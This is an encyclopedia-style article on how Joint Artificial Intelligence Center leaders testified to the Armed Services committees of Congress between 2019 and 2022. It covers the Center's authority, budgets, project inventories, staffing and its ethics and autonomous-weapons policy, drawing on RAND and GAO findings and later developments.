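# Congressional testimony by Joint Artificial Intelligence Center leaders, 2019–2022

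## The Center, the committees and the first questions from Congress

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC, or the Center) was the US Defense Department's first central office for artificial intelligence. The Department created it in June 2018 to speed up, spread and coordinate the military's use of AI, and merged it into a larger office in 2022. In between, its first director and several more senior officials testified about it to the Armed Services committees of Congress. The record of that testimony consists of hearing transcripts, witnesses' prepared statements and their written answers to lawmakers after the hearings.

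Congressional hearings were one of the few places where the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a new military office whose work was partly classified, had to explain itself to people who could challenge its answers. An official can end a press briefing at will, but in a hearing the legislators who write defense law choose the questions, and a dodged question stays in the public record.

### An office under the chief information officer

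In October 2016, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon's leaders, recommended a central, well-funded organization for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan (no relation to Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Center's first director) signed the Center's founding memo on 27 June 2018. The Department then had roughly 600 AI projects, according to MeriTalk.

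The memo put the Center under Dana Deasy, the Department's chief information officer, who oversaw its computing, networks and cybersecurity. It also required the armed services and defense agencies to coordinate with Deasy on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. Smaller projects stayed with whoever ran them. As Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) pointed out, the memo gave no clear role in the Center to Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering and a much more prominent advocate of military AI than Deasy.

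That omission mattered in Congress because, seven weeks earlier, a House subcommittee had proposed a council on AI policy and oversight in its part of the yearly defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5515* (2018), and had wanted Griffin's office to set it up. The lawmakers who followed the subject most closely and the Pentagon's leadership had thus chosen different offices to handle AI. The argument continued after the Center ended, and in August 2025 the Department moved the Center's successor under research and engineering, as CDAO (2025) announced.

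The Center's place in the hierarchy changed once, when a new law had it report to the deputy secretary instead of the chief information officer. The House version of the next defense act included the change by July 2020, according to *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (Eversden, 2020). The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to recommend national AI policy, had asked for the change. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary who helped lead the commission, called it "a very good first step" in April 2021, in remarks transcribed by Rev (2021).

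Work had also founded Project Maven, on which the Pentagon modeled much of the Center. His memo of April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), assigned a small team to automate part of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against ISIS. The team would organize people to label the video, build or buy algorithms to detect and classify objects in it, work out what computing power the job needed, and fit the results into existing military programs in 90-day sprints. Jack Shanahan ran the project from the Pentagon's intelligence office before he led the Center. By the time the Center opened, Google was withdrawing from Maven after protests by its employees, but Patrick Shanahan still named Maven as the Center's first large project. It looks odd in hindsight that the 2017 memo had Maven, with its single task,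 report directly to the deputy secretary when the Center, whose remit covered the whole Department, at first did not.

### What Section 238 required

Congress gave its own instructions in Section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. The section, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Research and development projects* (2018), does not mention the Center. It ordered the Secretary of Defense to establish "a set of activities" to coordinate the Department's work on AI and bring the technology into operational use, and to name, within a year, one senior official with principal responsibility for that coordination.

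The official's duties included writing a detailed strategic plan, using any flexibility in hiring and purchasing rules to field AI faster, working on ethical and legal policy for its use in operations, and regularly convening officials from across the Department. This last duty repeats, almost word for word, the purpose of the council that the House subcommittee had proposed in May. But the final law let the Secretary choose the official, so the job could go to someone outside Griffin's office.

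The official also had to give Congress a study within a year on advances in AI, the Department's competitiveness, and ways to organize, recruit and invest better. The Center sponsored work on the same objectives by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020) made recommendations to both the Department and Congress. The Secretary had a year to define AI. For the section itself, Congress supplied five alternative definitions, broad enough to cover both a robot that pursues goals and any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Any count of the Department's AI projects depends heavily on how those definitions are read.

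### The committees and the forms of testimony

The main product of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees is the yearly defense authorization act, which sets policy and authorizes spending. Separate appropriations committees provide the money. For fiscal 2019, the administration requested $708.1 billion for programs under the Armed Services Committees' jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act* (2019).

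Subcommittees do much of the detailed work, and the ones that handle new technology were responsible for AI. In the Senate, this was the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. The House panel had the same name in 2018, became the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities in 2019, and was replaced in 2021 by the Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems. These panels hold hearings and draft their own portions of the bill. In June 2019, the House subcommittee used its portion of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500* (2019) to propose a twice-yearly report on the Center.

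Testimony has three parts. Before a hearing, the witness submits a prepared statement. Other officials have usually reviewed it, so it is the best guide to the Department's agreed position. At the hearing, the chair enters the statement in the record, the witness summarizes it aloud, and members take turns asking questions, each with limited time. The spoken answers are less polished, and they make it easiest to see when a witness has no answer. Members can then send questions for the record, and the committee prints the written replies at the back of the official transcript. These replies tend to be more exact because the Department has had time to draft them.

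The written and spoken testimony differ in substance as well as tone. In December 2018, Deasy explained the $15 million threshold only in his prepared statement and gave the size of the Center's staff only when speaking.

### The hearing of 11 December 2018

The House subcommittee held its hearing on the Department's AI efforts before the Center had a director in place, so Deasy spoke for the Center. He appeared alongside Lisa Porter, Griffin's deputy. The session lasted an hour and ended when members had to leave for votes. The transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019).

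Deasy reported that the Center was "up and running and open for business", with nearly 30 people. He divided its work into two kinds. National Mission Initiatives were large projects on problems that several services shared, and the Center would lead them itself. Component Mission Initiatives belonged to a single service or agency, which could use the Center's tools and advice. Both would add to and use a "common foundation" of shared data, software libraries, standards and cloud services. Each early project was meant to produce something the next one could reuse.

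The prepared statement, Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, lists four early initiatives:

- analysis of surveillance imagery, which would take in Project Maven
- prediction of maintenance problems, starting with the Army's H-60 helicopters
- disaster relief, including responses to hurricanes and wildfires
- detection of intruders on the Department's networks

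Deasy also acknowledged there that the Center's authority was limited. It would coordinate AI projects above $15 million, but it would not control how the services carried them out or what they spent on them. It could press for common standards, and it would take on a greater role only "over time, when properly resourced". The word "oversight" in early press coverage had suggested a stronger role.

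Porter was the more cautious witness. She mainly asked the Department to judge AI by numbers tied to a particular military task. Her prepared statement (Porter 2018, in *Department Of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structures, Investments, And Applications*) illustrates why by comparing precision, the share of a system's hits that are correct, with recall, the share of all the real targets that it finds. A commercial image search for cats aims at precision, because users dislike wrong pictures and will never know which cats it missed. For someone searching satellite images for missile launchers, recall matters more. If a system flags ten launchers correctly and overlooks ninety, its precision is perfect but its recall is 10 percent, which could be disastrous. An algorithm tuned for precision may have poor recall, however good its commercial record.

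Porter added that the Department often had no benchmark for its existing systems, so nobody could tell whether an AI replacement would be worth the cost. Training data was also a problem. Recent advances in image recognition had depended on more than 50,000 workers labeling about 15 million images over two years, and algorithms trained on those images still did poorly on satellite imagery. Current systems were also brittle, unable to explain their results and easy to fool. Answering a later question, Porter said researchers at Berkeley had put tape on a stop sign and made an AI system read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

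Elise Stefanik, the New York Republican who chaired the subcommittee, first asked whether the United States was already falling behind. "Right now we are actually ahead," Porter replied, but warned that the country was in danger of losing its lead. Porter said China was investing heavily in universities and startups because it had understood what made the American system work. When Stefanik asked how to measure the lead, Porter pointed to academic talent in the United States, Britain and Canada, decades of federal research funding, and a private sector quick to turn research into products. These are sensible reasons for confidence, but they don't measure the lead and fall well short of the standard that Porter had just asked the Department to apply to its own algorithms.

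James Langevin of Rhode Island, the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), had told the witnesses that he wanted to understand how Deasy's office and Griffin's would divide the work. They answered consistently that the Center would handle what the military could use now, while research and engineering would work on what came next, and that each would pass lessons to the other. Langevin also asked how the Department would make sure that it owned the data it collected, and Deasy talked about formats and cloud storage. "You didn't answer my question," Langevin said. Deasy then conceded that it was too early to say, and that the Center would settle ownership case by case and build policy from there. Ralph Abraham of Louisiana asked who would own the algorithms. Deasy confirmed that commercial partners would own some of those in Maven, and Abraham urged the Department to set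 the rules before disputes began.

Several members worried about speed and staffing. Rick Larsen of Washington asked how a country that relies on private companies could compete with China's top-down approach. In reply, Deasy described a hub near Washington with branches beside universities. Don Bacon of Nebraska asked whether the purchasing rules needed to change. Deasy thought they did, because they required officials to define an end state a year or two ahead when he was trying to define the next 90 to 120 days. He did not name a rule to amend. Jody Hice of Georgia asked about recruiting. Deasy explained that ten skilled service members had joined the Center to work in pairs with experienced data scientists and would later take what they had learned back to their services.

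Stefanik returned to the hundreds of AI projects already under way and asked how the Center would absorb them. Deasy replied that some were business analytics rather than AI. He may have been right, though Section 238 defined AI broadly enough to include much of analytics. He promised less duplication of tools but gave no timetable. Neither witness answered Langevin's question about a common vocabulary for AI, although the Secretary had until August 2019 to adopt a definition.

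Marc Veasey of Texas began the only exchange about budgets, which concerned a five-year, $2 billion program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's long-range research arm. No member asked about the Center's own cost or autonomous weapons.

After the hearing, Larsen submitted the only written questions. Asked how well prepared recruits were to work with AI, Deasy called the existing workforce and recruiting pipeline "a critical shortfall". Using rough industry benchmarks, he estimated that the Department needed several thousand people with specific AI skills, while the Center had 30 employees. To address the shortfall, he recommended AI guidelines for schools, a career track for computer scientists in uniform, and scholarships and bonuses.

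### Who led the Center

Jack Shanahan became director soon after this hearing. Security Magazine's *Nand Mulchandani Assumes Role as Acting Director* reported that Shanahan handed over to Mulchandani, the Center's chief technology officer, on 1 June 2020. Mulchandani served until a permanent director arrived that autumn. The last row of the table lists the official who, at a 2022 U.S. House hearing, introduced the office that succeeded the Center.

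| Dates | Leader | Position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to early 2019 | Dana Deasy | Chief information officer, responsible for the Center before it had a director |
| Early 2019 to 1 June 2020 | Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, Air Force | First director |
| June to October 2020 | Nand Mulchandani | Acting director |
| October 2020 to 2022 | Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, Marine Corps | Second director |
| From February 2022 | John Sherman | Interim head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which took over the Center |

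## March 2019: what Shanahan told senators about progress and money

Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Center's director, testified to the Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities on 12 March 2019, three months after Deasy's appearance in the House. He had been in the job a little over two months. He testified alongside Peter Highnam, deputy director of DARPA, and Michael Brown, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit. The unit finds commercial technology and tests it for the military, usually within two years. When one of its tests succeeded, the Center was responsible for spreading the result.

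Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, chaired the hearing. Gary Peters of Michigan was the new ranking member, and two other senators attended, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The session lasted 76 minutes, and Ernst and Peters took turns chairing it because of votes on the Senate floor. Afterward Ernst, Peters, Heinrich and Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who had not attended, sent 28 questions for the record. Shanahan answered 20 of them, and most of the detail about money and data is in those replies.

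The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021) is the full record and the safest guide to who said what. *DOD's Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*, the Department's own news story by Cronk, lists DARPA's director, Steven Walker, as a witness and attributes Highnam's remarks to him. MeriTalk, reporting the same day, named Highnam.

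### Helicopters, disasters and the Common Foundation

Shanahan told the senators that the Center needed "early demonstrable wins". He expected them to come from the National Mission Initiatives, which the Center ran itself. The first two were H-60 helicopter maintenance and disaster relief, both of which Deasy had listed in December. The disaster relief project reused tools from Project Maven. The project on network intruders was due to follow in fiscal 2020. The Center was still defining the problem for a further project, on operations against a major military rival.

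Component Mission Initiatives, which the services and agencies would lead, were at an earlier stage. Shanahan's staff and the services were discussing ideas that included suicide prevention, preventive medicine and information operations.

The services did not have to bring their projects to the Center, and Shanahan told Heinrich that he needed to give them an incentive. He could offer funding and the Common Foundation of shared data and tools. The helicopter project, for example, would produce methods for cleaning maintenance records that a team working on another aircraft could use as a starting point.

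In his prepared statement, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Shanahan (2019) gave practical reasons for the choice of helicopter: there was "sufficient data available to train algorithms", the project would have defined criteria for return on investment, and it answered an order from the Secretary to improve maintenance readiness. He was much less confident about the data in his written reply to Hirono after the hearing. "Critical data elements are often missing, incorrect, or at too low resolution," he told her, and the services kept inconsistent records on related systems. Limited bandwidth on ships explained some of the gaps. For the time being, the Center relied on specialists to correct the records after the fact. Both accounts can be true, since a large set of records may be enough to start training a model and still be too poor to trust, but the prepared statement alone gave too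 optimistic a picture.

Brown gave firmer numbers. His unit had hired a company that forecasts maintenance for commercial airlines and had begun by checking its predictions against past repairs on the E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft. Early results suggested that if crews acted on the forecasts, unscheduled maintenance could fall by 28 percent across six E-3 subsystems and by more than 32 percent across ten subsystems of the C-5 transport. The Center planned to extend the method to more aircraft and to ground vehicles.

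According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Center's logistics team demonstrated its initial model on 11 February 2021, almost two years after the hearing. The model used old records to predict which aircraft would need an unusually long stay in major maintenance. GAO's description does not mention the H-60 and gives no figure for time or money saved. It is decent evidence that the Center built a model, but it does not show whether the work met the return-on-investment criteria that Shanahan had promised.

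The Common Foundation did worse. It opened for unclassified work in March 2021 and by that July had 100 users and seven projects, very few for a platform intended for the whole Department. Those figures come from a second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of February 2022, which dealt mainly with weapon systems. Officials blamed delays in completing the platform on the pandemic and on budget and contract problems, including the Department's cancellation of its main cloud-computing contract.

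Shanahan had warned of the cloud problem in 2019, when he told Heinrich in writing that without a Department-wide cloud the Center could build individual AI systems but could not give the services shared, constantly improving data and tools. By January 2023, according to GAO's page tracking the recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), officials had merged key parts of the Foundation into Advana, a data platform that Shanahan had mentioned to Peters in 2019 as a source of cleaned-up business records. GAO also reports that in September 2025 the Center's successor confirmed that the Department had discontinued the Foundation and developed alternatives to meet the same needs. Shanahan seems to have been right about what the Department lacked.

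### 511 projects and the $15 million rule

Ernst began the questioning by asking how DARPA, the Center and the services coordinated their work. Shanahan replied that the Department had 511 projects with AI as their primary focus in fiscal 2018, though the number varied depending on who was counting. He could not say whether all of them served a common goal. He wanted to start by learning the purpose and cost of each project for fiscal 2020, and he assured the services that he was not trying to threaten anybody's budget. He said a $200,000 research project at the University of Michigan might be exactly what the Department needed, but the question was whether the Department knew about it "at a central level."

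The Center's main tool for finding out was the $15 million coordination rule. Heinrich asked whether the services were following it. "Senator, it's not fully in place yet," Shanahan answered. The deputy secretary had signed the rule more than eight months earlier. Even when fully in place, the rule would not have covered Shanahan's own example, the Michigan project, because it cost only about $200,000, well below the threshold.

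Later reviews found that the Department did have trouble counting its AI projects and was slow to fix the problem. In June 2020, the Department's inspector general advised the Center to adopt a standard definition of AI and develop a process to account accurately for AI projects. That December, Congress, concerned about poor coordination, gave the Center 120 days to produce an inventory. The Center delivered it in April 2021, listing 685 projects.

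| Part of the Department | AI projects in the April 2021 inventory |
|---|---|
| Army | 232 |
| Navy | 215 |
| Air Force | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 33 |
| Other defense organizations | about 125 |

The Army figure comes from C4ISRNET's *Hundreds of AI projects underway as Defense Department eyes future combat* (2022) and the rest from Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). The rise from 511 to 685 projects is not evidence of growth, because the Center had changed its method. The new list left out classified work and anything paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, and officials could not estimate how many projects were missing. GAO surveyed 39 defense organizations and found that they had no consistent definition of AI or way of tracking it.

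Heinrich had also asked whether Shanahan could see the Department's total investment in AI. Shanahan replied in writing that the chief information officer would capture AI spending in the information technology budget from fiscal 2021, which he called a necessary first step. That year's technology budget included only 135 of the 685 projects, about a fifth, that the Center later listed in its inventory. The reporting rules exempted some programs, including those inside weapon systems, because officials could not readily identify them. The Center had to search other budget documents to find the remaining projects.

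### Enough authority, for now

Senators Peters and Heinrich each asked Shanahan whether he had the authorities he needed. When Peters asked about buying commercial technology, Shanahan said, "I do believe, at this moment, we have the authorities we need," but reserved the right to return in a year and make a different case. When Heinrich asked about coordinating the services' projects, Shanahan said that Section 238 would grant those authorities and that he believed he already had them.

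In December 2018 Shanahan had asked RAND to assess how well the Department was placed to use AI, and the resulting study soon contradicted the answer to Heinrich. Between April and August 2019, Tarraf's team at RAND held 59 interviews inside the Department and nine elsewhere in the federal government. They also interviewed people in companies and universities and compiled six historical case studies. They judged the Department "significantly challenged" on every dimension they examined, from data to talent. They also found that the Department had failed to give the Center the visibility, authority and resources for its task, "making it exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed".

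According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019), one of RAND's two remedies was to give the Center legal authority over budgets and personnel in the services. This would have required a new law and reversed Congress's recent efforts to return power to the service chiefs. The other remedy was to strengthen the services' own AI offices under existing law.

Shanahan may have said he had enough because, two months in, he believed it. He also depended on the goodwill of the services, and asking senators for power over their budgets would not have helped him win it. His answer gave the subcommittee no reason to act in the 2019 defense bill. Congress changed the Center's place in the hierarchy and its purchasing powers only later.

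Heinrich also asked what benchmarks Congress should hold the Center to, and by when. Shanahan gave the Center a year to deliver capabilities and two years "to begin to say, 'Are we changing the Department?'" He said National Mission Initiatives would have to show results worth their cost, and Component Mission Initiatives would depend on whether the services chose to come to the Center. He warned against expecting much from the first version of any algorithm, because its main use is to let operators explain what is wrong with it. He added that Project Maven's return was still hard to measure after almost two years.

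These deadlines were sensible, but without numbers nobody could tell whether the Center had met them. Tarraf's team made the same complaint about the Department's AI strategy, which had no baselines or metrics, and urged the Center to write a five-year plan that included both. After the two-year mark passed in March 2021, the Center was still developing performance indicators and expected to report its first figures in the last quarter of the year, according to GAO. In November 2020 it had also announced that it would move away from its own small technical demonstrations and concentrate on helping other parts of the Department, which made Shanahan's first measure harder to apply.

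### The fiscal 2020 request

The administration's fiscal 2020 budget request included $927 million for AI. Heinrich asked for a breakdown, and Shanahan's written reply, printed by the Senate Armed Services Committee, divided the sum among three programs.

| Program | Request, fiscal 2020 | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $409 million | 44% | Research on AI theory and applications |
| The Center | $268 million | 29% | Faster delivery of AI to the services |
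| Project Maven | $250 million | 27% | Analysis of drone video, expanding to still imagery and captured material |

The $927 million was not the Department's total spending on AI. The acting secretary of defense had classified the total as secret, and Shanahan offered to send it separately. The public figure therefore did not show what the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps were spending on their own projects, which was the spending the $15 million rule was supposed to make visible. Tarraf's team also reviewed the Department's AI investments, but put the results in an annex that is not public.

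The total for AI spending was secret, and it was also hard to calculate. Heinrich pointed out that AI had no budget line of its own, so the money was spread across lines with general titles or included in the cost of larger systems. Shanahan agreed. He wrote that for fiscal 2020 the Department was relying on its budget offices to ask each organization what it was spending, so the accuracy of the total presumably depended on the replies.

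Shanahan gave more exact figures for the Component Mission Initiatives. The Center expected to spend about $30 million, or about 11 percent of its request, on six to ten of them in fiscal 2020, at $3 million to $5 million each. He assured Heinrich that the request would cover all the support he expected to provide. A few million dollars might well attract a small office with a good idea and no budget, but it was unlikely to sway the managers of large programs, which the Center most needed to influence if it wanted common standards.

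GAO put the Center's budget at $89 million in fiscal 2019, $242.5 million in fiscal 2020 and $278.2 million in fiscal 2021. The fiscal 2020 budget was about a tenth less than the Center had requested but 2.7 times the previous year's. RAND conducted its interviews in fiscal 2019, so its finding about resources describes the Center before it received most of this money.

There was still no public total for the Department's AI spending. The Department requested $841 million for AI in fiscal 2021 and $874 million in fiscal 2022, but a Center official told GAO that neither figure covered all its AI investments. The 2021 inventory didn't include a total either. GAO had recommended a full plan for the inventory and its budget data. The Department produced one after an October 2023 White House order on AI led the government's budget office to ask for it.

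### Back offices and the audit

Ernst's last questions were about what she called the "more mundane, everyday uses of AI". Shanahan replied enthusiastically that software for repetitive clerical tasks would not make headlines but could bring benefits sooner than many of the Department's other AI projects. He thought finance was the place to start. The Center had not been working on this when he looked a couple of months earlier, and he was now trying to set up a small office for it.

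Asked whether AI could help the Department reach a clean audit, meaning an auditor's opinion that its accounts are reliable, Shanahan replied, "I'd say the answer to that is yes." He said the challenge would be working out how big the job was, and added that the Department's chief data officer was already looking at such applications.

Ernst put the same question to Highnam and Brown in writing. Brown replied that his unit was not focused on it, though commercial products could make the information more visible. Highnam was far more cautious than Shanahan. He wrote that an auditor needs common sense, close knowledge of the organization, and a command of accounting principles and defense purchasing rules, and that applying all of these was "well beyond current AI capabilities". Machine learning could help human auditors, for example by picking out fraudulent transactions, but using such tools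 well took years of training and experience. Commercial products would probably need changes to handle the Department's size and the expiry dates on its funds.

Shanahan was asked whether AI could help, while Highnam also considered whether it could do the auditor's work. Highnam's answer was more useful to a senator deciding what to pay for, because he explained what had to come first. He wanted the Department to automate routine steps and record how employees handled the exceptions, which would give later AI systems examples to learn from. He also wanted it to compare the lifetime cost of any AI product with that of existing methods.

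RAND's findings support some of Shanahan's optimism. Tarraf's team called administrative uses of AI "low-hanging fruit" compared with uses in combat, but expected that spreading them across the Department would take careful planning and significant investment in infrastructure. Highnam told Ernst that DARPA had already discussed the idea with the Department's finance and information systems agencies and that they planned to meet again.

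## March 2019: Shanahan's answers on talent, ethics, industry and China

Shanahan had told Peters and Heinrich that he had enough authority to buy technology and coordinate projects. But when Peters asked in writing whether the Center needed special pay or hiring powers to compete with private companies, Shanahan replied with his two most specific requests to Congress in the record.

### Too few experts

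The Center had only 30 people in March 2019, about as many as in December. Shanahan expected more than 50 within five months, but the Center would have no permanent positions until fiscal 2020 and was relying on staff lent by the services and other parts of the Department. He told Shaheen that he could ask the services for their best AI specialists, but "there's just not enough to go around", and that building the supply would take decades. His prepared statement listed data science, data engineering, machine learning and product management among the scarce skills.

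Shanahan first asked Peters for relief from the federal pay cap, which was then $166,500. The Department already had a separate personnel system for civilian cyber staff, the Cyber Excepted Service, which let it offer salaries closer to market rates. Shanahan wrote that this system solved many of his problems but not all.

He also wanted to offer retention incentives to employees who were moving within the Department. The existing rules allowed these payments only when someone was about to leave the government, so a data scientist with an offer from another Pentagon office did not qualify.

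A higher cap might have helped the Department win people from industry, but bonuses for internal moves would mostly have helped one Pentagon office outbid another, without easing a shortage across the Department. Shanahan did not say what salary he thought he needed to offer, how many candidates had turned the Center down, or how many specialists it ultimately needed.

Heinrich sent three written questions on the same problem. He asked whether the Department gave priority to recruiting computer scientists. Shanahan replied that there was "more work to do in this area" and suggested retention bonuses, exchanges with industry and coding lessons from grade school onward. Heinrich then asked about making computer science a core military skill with its own career tracks. Shanahan called himself "the strongest possible proponent" of having the services consider how to do this, but pointed out that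 the law makes them responsible for training. Finally, Heinrich asked whether one person should be in charge of recruiting people with technical skills, and Shanahan left that to each service too. He could not give the services orders, but he could have endorsed the career track for uniformed computer scientists that Deasy had proposed in December.

Shaheen raised immigration, a remedy that none of the witnesses had mentioned. She argued that American universities had depended for decades on talented people from abroad, and that discouraging them from coming or sending them home after they graduated was not in the country's interest. Nobody replied, and Ernst called on the next senator. The Department did not control immigration policy, and jobs that need a security clearance generally go to citizens, so the Center itself would have gained little at first. But Shanahan had just told Shaheen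 that the shortage was a problem for the whole of society, and his written list of remedies also omits immigration.

Brown and Highnam focused more on reaching experts without hiring them. DARPA had made 48 small research awards totaling $45 million, each within about 90 days of announcing the topic. Brown argued that commercial contracts would give the Department access to the ideas of people it might never be able to recruit. This was probably the more realistic short-term plan, though the Department still needed enough experts of its own to judge what it was buying.

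Congress eventually acted on pay, at least for cyber staff, in the fiscal 2026 defense act. President Trump signed it in December 2025, more than three years after the Center ceased to exist. The act requires higher pay for positions in the Cyber Excepted Service, according to AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Highlights Cybersecurity*. *Cyber Excepted Service (CES) Personnel System*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025), explains that the act also opened the system to critical roles in more commands and agencies that support U.S. Cyber Command. The system was an awkward fit for an AI office, since the U.S. Code provision behind it was headed "United States Cyber Command recruitment and retention".

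Retention was still a problem. A legislative proposal from the federal government's personnel agency, OPM (2024), included changing retention bonuses and exempting cyber staff from the limit on total pay. In April 2026 the Pentagon was again asking Congress for help, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon asks Congress for new tools to attract, retain cyber talent* (2026). It was short of about 20,000 cyber professionals, and some employees hesitated to join the Cyber Excepted Service because they feared it would limit their ability to change jobs. This evidence is about cyber staff, of whom AI specialists are at most a small part. Still, officials would probably not keep asking for such tools if Congress had fully met Shanahan's requests.

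### Ethics and autonomous weapons

Peters asked the witnesses for their biggest ethical concerns about military AI. Shanahan began by saying that the algorithms Project Maven had fielded were "light years away from SKYNET and full autonomous weapon systems". (Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) He accepted that lethal autonomous weapons worried people outside the Department most, and said that officials had to start thinking about the policy implications.

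He relied mainly on the Department's existing safeguards. Maven had tested every algorithm before fielding it. Anything the Department fielded would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and an existing policy governed autonomy in weapons. His own greatest concern was how well the algorithms performed, because some failed in unexpected ways. Highnam had shown the senators an example in which a system correctly recognized a photograph of a panda, then confidently called it a gibbon after researchers added visual noise that a person would not notice.

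Testing can catch failures like that one, but it can't settle whether a machine should be choosing human targets at all, a question that applies even to a weapon that works perfectly. Shanahan did not name any use of AI that he would rule out. Peters asked whether the witnesses were consulting philosophers and ethicists as well as engineers. Highnam said that there was "always more to do" and described an ethics panel that Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, had led at a DARPA conference the week before.

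The existing policy was Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets on their own once someone has activated them, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A service must put such a weapon through a special review before using it, unless an exception applies. However, this safeguard was untested when Shanahan cited it. Shortly before the directive's 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, confirmed that no part of the Department had ever triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

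That fits Shanahan's claim that such weapons were a long way off, but it would also fit a definition so narrow that it excluded real weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials have repeatedly declined to say which weapons have gone through review, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

Hirono asked in writing who in the Department was responsible for the ethical use of AI. Shanahan replied that responsibility would be "widely shared across the Department", among developers, trainers, leaders, end users and others. He said the Center would play a central role in helping to write the policies, while "precluding unnecessary restrictions" on its own development of AI. His answer to a similar question from Heinrich used much of the same wording, so this was presumably the Department's agreed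 position.

There is a reasonable case for shared responsibility. An AI system can go wrong because of its training data, its testing, the way a commander uses it or an operator's misplaced trust, and no single official could supervise all of that. Appointing an ethics chief might encourage everyone else to treat ethics as that person's job. The law of war already holds commanders responsible for the force they use, whatever the weapon.

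Shanahan's answer was a sound description of how a large organization works, but it was a poor answer to Hirono's question because she had asked for a name. The Department can share a duty and still have one official who answers for it. Without one, a developer can blame the operator, the operator can blame the tester, and Congress does not know whom to call. Congress had already partly settled the matter in Section 238, which required the Secretary to name a senior AI official by August 2019 and made ethical policy part of that official's job. Shanahan could have told Hirono that the appointment was coming and who was likely to get it.

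He did point Hirono to the Defense Innovation Board, which was drafting ethical principles for military AI and holding public sessions where critics could speak. The Board approved its recommendations on 31 October 2019, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles on 24 February 2020:

| Principle | What it asks of the Department |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use |
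| Equitable | Staff take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its data, methods and design |
| Reliable | Each system has a well-defined use, and staff test its safety and effectiveness for that use |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off |

Esper made the Center the focal point for putting the principles into practice. The principles went further than Shanahan's testimony, especially in requiring a way to shut systems down, but they did not name one person who would answer for failures or ban any type of weapon.

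The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies the principles to AI in weapons. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that it still requires commanders and operators to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the Department was serious about having a policy but judged this one inadequate to the ethical and legal risks.

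Two developments put pressure on the policy in 2026. The Pentagon began the year with three memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. How strongly the principles apply to weapons programs therefore depends partly on what each revision keeps.

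Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to require human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. Its draft defense bill, finished on 10 June, would require that operators be able to supervise and stop these weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Department would have to keep records of how systems select targets and a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It was only a committee draft, and it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons while regulating them.

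The Department's answer to Hirono's question has become narrower. An official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". Shanahan had also named developers and trainers. The official added that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That promise goes further than the 2023 directive, which does not require a person to approve each target.

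"Light years" fairly described Maven's software in 2019, but it was a weak reason to postpone hard decisions. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its mission covers unmanned systems in general, many of which people still control remotely, so the plan does not show that fully autonomous weapons have arrived.

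### Why Google left Maven

Peters also sent written questions to Shanahan, the former director of Project Maven, asking why Google had pulled out of the project and what the Department was doing to keep working with the best minds in Silicon Valley.

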